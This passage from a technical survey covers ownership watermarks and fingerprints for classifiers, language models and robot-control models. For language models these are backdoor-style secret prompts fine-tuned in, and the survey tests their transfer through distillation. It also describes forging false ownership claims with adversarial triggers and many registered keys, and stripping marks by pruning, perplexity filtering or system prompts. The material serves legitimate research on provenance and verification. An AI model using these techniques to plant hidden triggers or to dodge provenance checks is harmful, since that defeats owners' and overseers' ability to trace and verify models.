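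An ownership claim against that CIFAR-10 surrogate would fail at the usual e of 0.5. Szyller and colleagues propose raising e to 0.8, which requires 50 matches out of 250. An independent model reaches 50 with a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. That probability is low enough to be convincing against one client whom the owner already suspects, but in a search through a million clients, one or two trigger sets would match by chance. A threshold of 60 would reduce the risk across all clients to about 1 in 8,000, and the surrogate would still narrowly pass with 62 matches.

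However, 250 is a generous number of triggers. The calculation behind DAWN gives only 109 for a ten-class task, and a quarter of those is 27. An independent model would match at least that many by chance with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, so the owner would need other evidence to single out the client before testing.

A thief would find it hard to remove the false labels from the training data. Szyller and colleagues tried a published detector meant to identify poisoned examples by the activations they produce in the trained network. It caught 27% of the triggers but also discarded 26% of the clean data, no better than removing examples at random. Each false label is a separate exception, so the triggers do not form a cluster for the detector to find.

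The mark weakens when someone trains a second surrogate on the first one's answers. The first surrogate's operator has no reason to falsify answers, so a second surrogate trained on different queries learns from almost none of the original false labels. For the three large networks, the second surrogates scored 1 to 10 points below the owner's model and returned 10 to 18% of the false labels. For the small networks, where the thief had few genuine images, test accuracy fell to 30–49%.

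All of these second copies escape detection at an e of 0.5, but the traffic-sign copy matched about nine of 51 triggers. If an independent model matches each trigger with a probability of 1/43, it would match nine or more by chance about twice in a million trials. Pruning also left more matches than chance would explain. One level of pruning lowered the first traffic-sign surrogate's test accuracy by only 0.3 points and its trigger accuracy from 73% to 33%, or 17 matches. That is too few for an e of 0.5, but under the same assumption the probability of matching so many by chance is about 10⁻¹⁵.

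## False ownership claims and the safeguards against them

A probability such as 10⁻¹⁵ for the pruned traffic-sign surrogate is evidence only if the claimant chose the triggers without looking at the suspect model. A dishonest claimant can send any rival's model a few thousand inputs, record 100 of its mistakes, and present those inputs and answers as a secret trigger set. The model is certain to match all 100 labels because they are its own answers, but with ten classes the binomial formula still gives a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

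*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a false claimant to examine the model before choosing a key. Its watermark is for spiking networks, whose neurons send each other brief pulses, and uses the network's internal states instead of its labels. Each bit of the mark specifies whether a particular neuron should be above or below its firing threshold at a set time after the network receives a secret input. On a language model with 215 million parameters, a claim had to match at least 51 of 64 bits. None of 30,000 fresh random keys did so on any of 20 marked models or an unmarked one. This agrees with theory, since 64 fair coin tosses give at least 51 heads about once in a million trials.

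They tested dishonest claims on a smaller network that carried no watermark. A random key matched 13 of its 32 bits, and a claimant who could adjust only the secret input matched 18. A claimant who inspected the network before choosing the neurons and bits matched all 32.

### Commitments and timestamps

The remedy is to make owners fix their trigger sets before the suspect model exists, which they can do in secret with a commitment. A simple kind uses a hash function H. To commit to a trigger or label x, the owner draws a long random string r and publishes

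c = H(x, r)

To open the commitment, the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. A commitment needs two properties:

- Hiding means that c tells nobody anything useful about x. This is why r is necessary. A label in a ten-class task has only ten possible values, so without r anyone could hash all ten and see which one fits.
- Binding means that the owner cannot find a different x and r that give the same c, and so cannot later replace a label with one that suits the case better.

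Adi and colleagues commit to each picture and each label separately. This takes 200 commitments for 100 triggers, but the owner can then open some and keep the rest closed.

A commitment does not prove its own date, so the owner publishes it on a public record with timestamps, such as a blockchain. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership and described a general procedure that covers them all. For a trigger set that the owner trains into the model, it works like this:

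1. The owner chooses the triggers and labels and trains the model on them.
2. The owner publishes a timestamped commitment to their own identity, the model, the triggers and the labels.
3. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitment and the judge checks that it is valid.
4. The judge runs the triggers through the owner's model, which has to return enough of the assigned labels, and confirms that those labels are wrong.
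5. The judge sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts the matches. Access to its public service is enough, and its operator need not know about the test.
6. If the suspect's developer has also published a timestamped commitment, the judge accepts the claim only if the owner's is older.

The final step also resolves disputes with a thief who adds a second mark to a stolen model, because the thief's commitment will be later. But it protects only developers who have made a commitment, and in 2024 Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. A claimant could query a model without one, then commit to its mistakes and still satisfy all six steps, unless the judge accepted other proof of the model's age.

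### Proving ownership in public

A judge who sees the triggers could leak them, and a thief could then use them to train the watermark out of the model. Adi and colleagues sketch a procedure that lets an owner prove ownership to anyone, as often as necessary, without revealing the triggers. It uses a zero-knowledge argument, a cryptographic exchange that convinces someone that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The owner uses it to show that they can open the published commitments and that the suspect model returns nearly all of the committed labels.

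One part of the test doesn't fit into such an argument. Somebody has to confirm that the labels are wrong, because a claimant who committed to ordinary photographs with correct labels would match every accurate model. Only a person looking at the pictures can do this, so the owner gives up some of the triggers:

1. The owner commits to 4n pictures and labels, for example 400.
2. The owner hashes the whole list of commitments to get 400 random-looking bits, one for each pair. Anyone can recompute these bits.
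3. The owner opens every pair whose bit is 1, which is about half of them, so that anyone can check that their labels are wrong.
4. The owner trains the model on the remaining 200 or so, which stay secret.
5. In a dispute, the owner runs the zero-knowledge argument on those 200.

A correctly labelled pair has a one in two chance of staying closed, so k such pairs all stay closed with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Someone making a false claim can change the random strings and hash again until the bits are favourable. Getting 20 correctly labelled pairs past the check would take about a million attempts, but 100 would take about 10³⁰. Adi and colleagues therefore allow for up to n correct labels among the 2n secret pairs. In the worst case, all of the suspect model's misses fall on the other n, so the effective tolerated error rate is 2e instead of e. Starting with more pairs reduces this effect.

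Both sides need the suspect model's parameters to construct the argument, so the procedure doesn't work on a model available only through an online service. Adi and colleagues left an efficient version as an open problem.

### Registration and disputes in DAWN

A service that marks its answers cannot commit to its triggers before release, because they come from its clients' queries. In the scheme by Szyller and colleagues, the service first publishes a commitment to its model, then one to each client's trigger set. It publishes updated versions of a client's trigger-set commitment as that client sends more queries.

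When the service accuses somebody, the judge looks up the client's trigger set and the service's model in the public record and checks that the model was recorded first. The judge then tests both the suspect model and the service's model on the triggers. The service's model must give unaltered predictions that all differ from the false labels. An accused developer can appeal only if they have published a commitment to their own model, which they give to the judge in confidence. If it answers the triggers exactly as the suspect model does, the judge compares the dates of the developer's and the service's commitments, and the older model counts as the original.

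These rules compare the ages of the models but do not require the trigger set to be older than the suspect model. Suppose a service commits to its model in January and a rival releases an independent one in June. The service can query the rival's model, collect inputs on which the two models disagree, and register them in July as the trigger set of an invented client. The service would then pass every check and win the appeal.

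Liu and colleagues add a check that each false label follows from the service's secret key. This slows the fraud, but with ten classes, roughly one disagreement in nine would still match the key by chance. It would be better to reject any trigger set created after the suspect model. Honest services could comply by registering their trigger sets often.

### Claims that meet every deadline

Liu and colleagues then showed that a false ownership claim can succeed even when the claimant commits to a trigger set in time and knows nothing about the suspect model. Their attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Alterations that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. The claimant uses their own models to make 100 such pictures, commits to them with their wrong labels, and waits for somebody else to release a model.

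To make the pictures work on models that don't exist yet, the claimant trains several models independently and looks for alterations that fool them all. Write F₀ for the model that the claimant will present as their own, F₁ to Fₙ for the others, and ℓ for the ordinary loss on one example. The combined loss for an altered picture x̂ is

L = ℓ(F₀(x̂), y) + (1/n) · Σ ℓ(Fᵢ(x̂), y)

If the scheme accepts any wrong label, y is the correct label and the program changes the picture to raise L. If the scheme requires a particular wrong label, y is that label and the program changes the picture to lower L. The program takes 100 small steps and keeps every pixel within 16 units of its original value, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. The content of the pictures stays easy to recognise.

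The attack takes little computing time. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues needed a little over three hours on one graphics processor. They trained ten extra models at 18 minutes each, then made the triggers in about 14 minutes.

The tests covered four watermarks, shown in the table, and two fingerprinting methods, which identify a model by features it already has. The "blind" watermark uses an encoder to make triggers that look like ordinary photographs. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of false triggers that an innocent model matched. The numbers in brackets are the thresholds under the mixed rule, which averages the results for independent models and surrogates, and the extracted rule, which uses the lowest result among the surrogates.

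| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten classes | Amazon's face service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures (Adi) | 94.3 (29.0, 48.0) | 72.6 (23.5, 32.0) | 68.4 (42.4, 59.0) |
| Entangled | 69.3 (32.9, 64.0) | 87.6 (37.5, 63.0) | 68.0 (2.9, 2.0) |
| Blind | 94.3 (61.5, 100) | 72.6 (65.0, 100) | 68.4 (55.5, 56.0) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (38.5, 76.0) | 87.6 (42.5, 82.0) | 68.0 (26.0, 45.0) |

The innocent CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models had a different architecture from the claimant's and were trained on different photographs. When the models shared an architecture or training photographs, the claimant usually did even better. Every false claim passed under the mixed rule, and so did those based on fingerprints.

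Under the extracted rule, the blind watermark resisted false claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only because its threshold was 100%, which a thief could evade by removing a single label. Liu and colleagues report that only this scheme resisted the extracted rule, but the false claim under DAWN also failed on CIFAR-10, where it reached 69.3%, below the threshold of 76.0%.

The claimant's model can be much less accurate than the one they claim. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% test accuracy was enough to beat all the mixed thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3%.

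The last column shows the only test on a commercial model, Amazon's Rekognition, which detects features of faces. Liu and colleagues made the triggers with a model trained on a public collection of face photographs. The task had two labels, so each picture had only one possible wrong label, and random answers would match it about half the time. Random answers would match at least 68 out of 100 only about once in 5,000 trials, so the alterations probably steered the service towards the wrong labels. But several of the thresholds are below 50%, and pictures that only made the service's answers random could have passed those.

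### The assumption that fails

The binomial test requires each label to be drawn at random, independently of its picture. In the attack, the claimant either picks the label that the model already gives the altered picture or alters the picture until the model gives it the chosen label. Drawing labels at random is therefore not enough if the claimant can still change the pictures afterwards.

The suspect model and the trigger set never influenced each other, but both depend on what networks tend to learn from the same kind of photographs. The usual formula gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁶ for an innocent CIFAR-10 model that matches 94 of 100 false triggers, although the experiments show that this is normal for these triggers.

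Adi and colleagues' proof of non-trivial ownership fails for a related reason. It assumes that a model that errs on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs will match at most that share of a claimant's false labels on such inputs. But ε is an average, and a claimant can choose inputs that models get wrong. Opening half of the commitments would not expose the fraud, because the public would see recognisable photographs whose labels are indeed wrong.

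### What a judge can check

In all of these papers, the judge is a role in a protocol and the disputes are experiments, so the papers provide no evidence of how a real court would treat a match. They do suggest several checks against false claims.

The most useful safeguard is for the judge to train a few independent models and run the triggers through them. If the claim would succeed against those models too, the judge rejects it. Independent CIFAR-10 models match about 94% of the false triggers' labels but only about 10% of the random labels in a genuine watermark, so even one 18-minute training run would probably expose the fraud. The judge's models may not need to be as good as the one in dispute, because triggers made with weak models also worked on stronger ones.

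Liu and colleagues point out that a claimant who files many disputes could learn how the judge's models behave and make triggers that don't fool them. They suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them. The check also depends on timestamps, because a claimant who can query the suspect model before committing to the triggers can tailor them to fool that model but not the judge's models.

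The judge could instead choose the triggers, so that the claimant cannot manipulate them. But every owner would then need the judge's help before releasing a model, even though few models will ever be in dispute. This approach is also impossible for DAWN, whose triggers come from clients. DAWN's clients could sign their queries so that the service cannot alter them later, but a dishonest service could still have a cooperating client send altered pictures.

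A cryptographic proof that the claimant ran the prescribed program correctly does not help with watermarks, because the claimant supplies the pictures the program starts from and the proof cannot show where they came from.

Innocent developers can also use adversarial training to make their models more robust to altered pictures. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the mixed threshold of 29.0% for abstract pictures. Test accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training generally takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. A claimant can also weaken this protection by altering the pictures more strongly.

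### Triggers generated from a key

A scheme can also take the choice of pictures away from the owner by computing them from a secret key. In ChainMarks, Choi and colleagues hash a key K to get the last trigger and then hash each trigger to get the one before it:

B_L = F(K), and Bᵢ₋₁ = F(Bᵢ)

F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and L is the number of triggers. The triggers look like random noise. Their labels come from the owner's digital signature, which can be as simple as a hash of the owner's name. The signature is written as a number in base C, where C is the number of classes, and each digit gives the label of one trigger.

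A claimant who alters any picture breaks the chain, and methods for finding adversarial examples cannot work backwards through a hash function. Choi and colleagues report that this kind of attack succeeded against all four older schemes they tested, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but failed against ChainMarks.

The chain also lets an owner reveal the triggers in stages. If the owner discloses the twentieth trigger, anyone can compute the first 19 from it, but nobody can compute the later ones, so the owner can still use those in another dispute.

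To set the threshold for matching labels, Choi and colleagues extend the simulation in which they fed random inputs to an unmarked model. Some classes never appear among the first 10 million inputs, so they continue until one of those classes does. On CIFAR-100 this took another 11.5 million inputs on average, so the 49 missing classes have a combined probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁸. They then use a normal approximation to estimate how many labels a false claimant would match by luck. For CIFAR-10 with 100 triggers, the estimated probability is 84% for at least ten matches, 0.15% for 12 and about 2 × 10⁻¹² for 14, so they consider 14 matches sufficient.

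A threshold of 14 is unsafe when an unmarked model strongly favours one class. A claimant who knows that class, or can guess it from similar models, could vary the spelling of a company name until the signature contains the class at least 14 times, which takes about eight attempts. Reaching 30 takes about 40 million attempts, which is still easy for a computer, but reaching 90 is infeasible. A judge who accepts such keys should specify exactly what the owner signs and set the threshold well above 14.

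Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put a digital signature into each trigger instead. A circuit beside the network returns the false label only if the signature is valid, so nobody without the owner's private key can make a new trigger. Like the separate branch of Zhao and colleagues, the circuit does not carry over to a surrogate trained on the model's answers.

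### Registering many keys

Even when triggers must be generated from a key, a claimant can register many keys and later open only the one that happens to fit. Riaño and colleagues mention this risk, and its size can be calculated from the binomial formula. Suppose a claimant commits to a million keys, each generating 50 triggers with labels drawn from ten classes. At the 0.1% level, a claim needs at least 14 matches, which an independent model reaches for 0.029% of keys. About 290 of the million keys would succeed against any given innocent model, and all of them would have genuine early timestamps. A single published hash can cover the whole list, so registering the keys takes little effort.

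The judge could apply the Bonferroni correction, but would need to know how many keys the claimant registered. A claimant can hide keys in a list they never reveal in full, or register them under other names.

The fraud takes much more work if the claimant's own committed model must return nearly all of the labels. The claimant would have to train every key into some model, and each model can hold only a limited number of trigger sets. DAWN cannot use this safeguard because the owner's model is never trained to return the false labels.

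A very strict threshold protects against false claims even when nobody knows how many keys there are. If each claim has at most a 2⁻⁶⁴ probability of succeeding by luck, the probability that any of a million keys succeeds is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. With 50 triggers and ten classes, the suspect model would then have to match 32 labels instead of 14. A surrogate that returns each trigger label with probability 0.4 would almost never match 32, so an owner who expects the watermark to weaken needs a larger trigger set.

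## Secret prompts as trigger sets in language models

In a language model, each trigger is a secret prompt, and its label is a reply chosen by the owner. A short round of further training, called fine-tuning, teaches the model to give that reply. An independently trained ten-class classifier matches about a tenth of the labels by chance, so a strict test against false claims needs dozens of triggers. A language model can answer with almost any text, so chance matches are much rarer and ten triggers may be enough.

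Researchers usually call this method fingerprinting, because in work on language models "watermark" normally means a signal hidden in generated text. Unlike fingerprinting methods for classifiers, this method adds the identifying feature to the model.

### One reply for every prompt

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early trigger set for models that generate text. The owner writes ten secret prompts, each made of random classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names or arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The owner then trains the model to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training data also includes five ordinary instructions for every secret prompt, to keep the gibberish from degrading the model. Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters on these 60 examples takes under a minute on one graphics processor.

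The watermark faded quickly when the owner adjusted all the parameters in this way. After further fine-tuning on other data, 10 of the 11 models gave the reply to only 32 to 44% of the prompts. The owner mostly solved this problem by putting the gibberish inside a conversation that asks an assistant to decrypt a message, and by training the model to predict only the reply, not the gibberish.

Another version stores part of the mark in a small private module. The mark survived completely, but the owner needs some of the suspect model's parameters to use this version. Simply comparing parameters is no substitute, because the distances for related and unrelated models overlap. The average distance from the weights of LLaMA2 7B ranged from 0.7 to 189 for its known descendants and from 115 to 145 for three unrelated models.

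### Replies drawn by a hash

When all prompts share one reply, ten matches rest on a single choice, and a thief who discovers the reply can filter it out. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, give each prompt its own reply:

1. The owner writes ten questions, which are either strings of random tokens or sensible but unusual questions.
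2. The owner lists 256 ordinary replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, the owner hashes the question together with all ten questions and the whole list.
4. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, picks the reply.

Changing one question therefore reassigns the replies to all ten. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives each assigned reply with a probability of at least 90%. A second term in the loss keeps the model's answers to other questions close to those of the original model.

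The training examples also pair the secret questions with many system prompts. A system prompt is an instruction that a service's operator adds to every conversation, such as "answer like a pirate". Without this variety in training, the pirate instruction alone hid the mark in every model tested.

A claim succeeds if the suspect model's answers to at least two of the ten questions begin with the assigned replies. If each answer has a 1 in 256 chance of matching, the binomial formula gives a probability of 0.067% for two or more matches. For three or more, it is

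P(M ≥ 3) = Σ (10 choose j) · (1/256)^j · (255/256)^(10 − j), summed over j from 3 to 10, ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in 143,000.

The figure of 1/256 is an upper limit, as long as no listed reply is the beginning of another. As with a classifier's random labels, this limit holds whatever the model tends to answer. The rate can be lower because an answer that begins with none of the listed replies cannot match. When Russinovich and colleagues measured unmarked models, the average probability of the assigned reply ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. They use 10⁻³ to be safe, which makes the probability of two or more matches 4.48 × 10⁻⁵.

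### Two ways to defeat the calculation

That false positive rate applies to a single pass through the ten questions. Most services generate text partly at random, so an owner who repeats a question may get a different answer. Russinovich and colleagues calculate how many passes a marked model needs for a 99% chance of two different matches. After further fine-tuning, most cases needed fewer than ten passes, but one needed 270.

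Each extra pass also gives an unmarked model another chance to match. If its chance is 10⁻³ per question on each pass, it will produce two different matches within 25 passes about 2.4% of the time, and within 270 passes about 72% of the time. The owner has to fix the number of passes in advance and include it in the calculation.

The second problem is deliberate forgery, which is feasible because the test requires only two of the ten replies to match. Russinovich and colleagues, however, consider it infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten is 1 in 256¹⁰. A dishonest claimant can put ten questions to a rival's model, add the openings of its answers to the list of replies, and reorder the list until the hash assigns two of them correctly. If the model answers consistently, this takes about 1,500 attempts, which a computer can make almost instantly. The owner therefore still needs a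 dated commitment to the questions and the list.

### Why the chance often has to be measured

If the owner does not use a key to draw the secret replies at random from a list, no formula gives the chance that an unmarked model will produce them. That chance depends on both the reply and the prompt. "Sure" is a common way to begin an answer to a request, while the Japanese word for hedgehog is an unlikely answer to most English questions unless they ask about Japanese animal names. Language models also learn from similar text and often respond in similar ways, so a reply that one unmarked model gives may be common among others. The owner therefore has to measure the chance on unmarked models, as with classifier labels that are not random.

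*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) makes the test more like the classifier case by reducing every answer to a letter. The owner records a private target letter, from A to D, for each prompt. A fixed program extracts the letter from the suspect model's answer, or records that there is none, and the owner compares the share of matches with a threshold registered in advance. If the owner uses a key to draw the targets uniformly at random, an unrelated model has at most a one in four chance of matching each target, so an owner who allows for many misses needs more than ten prompts.

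### Storing thousands of prompts

Proving a claim of ownership can reveal the secret prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that each prompt works only once, and they try to store as many as possible in the model.

The secret prompts are ordinary English sentences, and the replies are words to which the model gives a low but not negligible probability. To choose a reply, the owner ranks the possible next words by probability and sets aside the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches 80%. The owner then picks one of the next three at random. Suppose that after "The sky was" the model gives "blue" a probability of 45%, "dark" 25% and "clear" 12%. These add up to 82%, so the reply comes from the next three words, perhaps "grey", "full" and "pink".

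Because the reply sounds natural, the model needs to change less to learn it. Llama-3.1-8B trained on 1,024 prompts with these replies averaged 61.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.8 when the replies were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. After further fine-tuning, the model still gave 77% of the natural replies but only 9% of the random ones. Nasery and colleagues stored up to 24,576 prompts without a significant drop in the benchmark average.

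The disadvantage is that each match is weak evidence. The reply is one of only three candidates, so an independent model's chance of matching is guaranteed only to be at most one in three. At that limit, an independent model would match at least three of ten prompts 70% of the time. With 100 prompts, by Hoeffding's inequality, requiring at least 52 matches keeps the false positive rate below 0.1%. A copy that retains 77 of the 100 replies passes this test.

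A large supply of prompts also lets an owner mark each customer's copy differently. Colluding customers could compare their copies' answers and refuse to respond whenever the answers differ. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues assign each prompt to a random selection of copies, so that all the colluders share some prompts, which cause no disagreement. They simulated 2,048 copies and three colluders, giving each copy a 24.3% chance of receiving any given prompt. With 2,048 prompts, all three colluders share about 29 on average. With more than 2,048 prompts, the owner could nearly always identify at least one colluder.

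### Two designs from 2026

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, write 132 prompts that mix words and grammar from several languages, most of them less common in training data. They expect later fine-tuning, which is mostly in English, to disturb such words less. In a test on one model, the training signal reaching these words was 24 times weaker than the signal reaching the words in English triggers, but still more than five times the average across the vocabulary.

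They store the prompts by editing the weights directly. Let W be the weights of a layer and K₀ a matrix of the inputs that ordinary English and Chinese text produces there. They first look for an edit Δ with

ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

which leaves the layer's response to such text unchanged. They then weaken the parts of the edit that lie outside the directions typical of the trigger's language. This second step generally breaks the exact equality, so the evidence that the edit is harmless comes from benchmarks.

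*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) describes PROSE, a watermark made of a few secret sentence structures. The owner fine-tunes the model to use these structures in the conclusions of its answers on one subject, such as mathematics. The wording and the numbers can vary as long as the relations between the parts of the sentence stay the same. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics questions, rather than a fixed set of secret prompts, and counts the answers that use one of the structures.

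Unmarked models sometimes use these structures too, so Sun and colleagues measured how often and took 2.95% as a cautious upper limit. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a threshold of 22 out of 100 answers. The exact binomial formula would give ten, so their test is stricter than that rate requires. The three marked models used the structures in 96 to 100 answers.

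### How well the marks last

The table shows results from the designers' own tests, except for two entries under changed system prompts, which come from Russinovich and colleagues.

| Design | Secret prompts | Benchmark scores | After further fine-tuning | Under changed system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, conversation version | About 10 | Slight gain over 24 tasks | 100% of replies in 11 of 12 tests, 75% in the other | Under 4% (outside test) |
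| Chain & Hash, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 | Changes of 1% or less | Two matches within 1 to 25 passes | Over 99% with random questions |
| Scalable Fingerprinting, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | No significant drop | 77% of replies | Under 10%, or about 90% with a chat format (outside test) |
| Mixed-language prompts, Qwen3.5-9B | 132 | MMLU fell from 72.5 to 72.3, averaged over three models | 88% and 94% of replies | Not reported |
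| PROSE, Qwen2.5-3B | None fixed | Average gain on six small tests | Recognised in 4 of 4 tests | Recognised in 4 of 4 tests |

The older marks did worse in tests by developers of competing methods. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned marked copies of Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets and could still recognise Instructional Fingerprinting in three cases, Chain & Hash in two and Scalable Fingerprinting in none. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging a marked model's parameters with another model's quickly erased Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash.

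The outside tests also disagree. Instructional Fingerprinting almost vanished under most of the system prompts that Russinovich and colleagues used, but Sun and colleagues recognised it in 11 of 12 tests with other system prompts. Sun and colleagues accepted one correct reply out of eight as proof, which is safe only if unmarked models almost never give that reply.

Heavy pruning remains a problem for marks stored as individual replies. When Cui and colleagues set 40% of the weights in Qwen3.5-9B to zero, the model gave only 17% of its assigned replies. With 132 separate replies that unmarked models almost never give, that rate would still produce about 22 matches, which could support a claim.

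### Looking for harm

A classifier has one test accuracy, but a language model has many abilities, and an average score can hide a mark's damage to one of them. Chain & Hash with natural questions lowered the base Llama-3-8B model's score on school mathematics problems by 6.2%, while its score for following instructions rose by 17%. The rise probably came from the varied instructions in the training examples rather than the mark itself. Such gains make it hard to isolate the harm from the secret replies.

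Small benchmarks can also miss moderate losses. Sun and colleagues used about 100 questions in most of their tests. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points, so neither their average gain of 4.9 points nor the lack of a visible loss is strong evidence about the watermark's effect.

The other possible harm is accidental activation, in which a customer's ordinary prompt triggers the secret reply. In most tests of Instructional Fingerprinting, prompts that resembled the secret ones rarely or never triggered the reply, but in one fine-tuned model they did 36% of the time. Ordinary instructions never triggered it. English phrases are riskier as secret prompts because customers may type them by chance. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which such a phrase at the end of a sentence caused false activation about 60% of the time.

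Gibberish avoids this problem but is easy to filter out. A common filter measures perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Average perplexity was 1,302 for gibberish prompts and 96 for mixed-language ones, close to the 89 for ordinary instructions. Cui and colleagues found no accidental activation when they placed the mixed-language prompts inside natural-sounding questions.

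### Copies trained on the model's answers

Like a classifier's trigger set, a secret prompt usually fails to mark a surrogate, because the thief never sends it to the original model. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing language-model backdoors do not transfer effectively through distillation.

Sun and colleagues trained surrogate models on 1,000 answers from marked models and varied the share of mathematics questions. None of the five rival marks they tested was recognisable in any surrogate. PROSE was not recognisable without mathematics questions, but it was once they made up 5% of the total. At that share, 57 of 100 test answers used its secret structures. The mark is present in ordinary answers about mathematics, so a thief who trains a surrogate on them to gain that ability unknowingly copies the mark too.

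If the secret prompts appear in the training data, a surrogate can learn the behaviour from those examples. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compared surrogates with models trained on such examples without the original model. For Llama and Gemma, both kinds of model learned the backdoor almost equally well, so the original model contributed little. The Gemma surrogates responded only when the trigger came at the end of the instruction, while the original responded to it anywhere. An owner who tests only one position could miss such a copy.

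Models can sometimes pass on hidden traits through unrelated text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), training an original model on the questions of a science benchmark raised its surrogates' scores on that benchmark, even when the surrogates learned only from number sequences the original had written. This does not show that a secret reply would transfer the same way, but a thief cannot be sure that data that looks clean carries no mark.

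Owners can also mark all the text that a service produces, much as DAWN marks a share of a classifier's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) does this and tests for the mark in models fine-tuned on the text. The test can use related questions, so the owner does not need to know exactly which answers the thief used.

### Use by developers

There is little public evidence that these marks are in use. Russinovich and colleagues work at Microsoft and have released their code, and some of Nasery's co-authors work at the company Sentient. Both teams report experiments on openly available models, and neither describes a mark in a commercial product. This is weak evidence about how common such marks are, since a developer has good reason to keep one secret.

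### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into a robot's movements. For these models, a false label would be a wrong movement, which could be dangerous. Ordinary movements are also poor evidence of copying, because two good models perform the same task in much the same way.

GuardVLA, the system in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoids false movements by hiding a six-bit message in the training images and leaving the correct actions unchanged. To check a suspect model, the owner substitutes a private detector for two parts of the model, the one that passes on image features and the one that produces actions. Across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, marking changed the success rate by between −2.8 and +3.6 percentage points. The detector's average confidence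 was above 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones, and it stayed near 100% for a marked model fine-tuned on new tasks.

The detector needs to be checked against independent models, because an earlier version, which replaced only the part that produces actions, reported with 98% confidence that an unmarked official model carried the mark. The method also requires access to the model's internal connections, which the operator of a stolen copy may refuse. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) instead aims to detect copying from the commands that reach the robot's motors, since these may be all that an owner can record.
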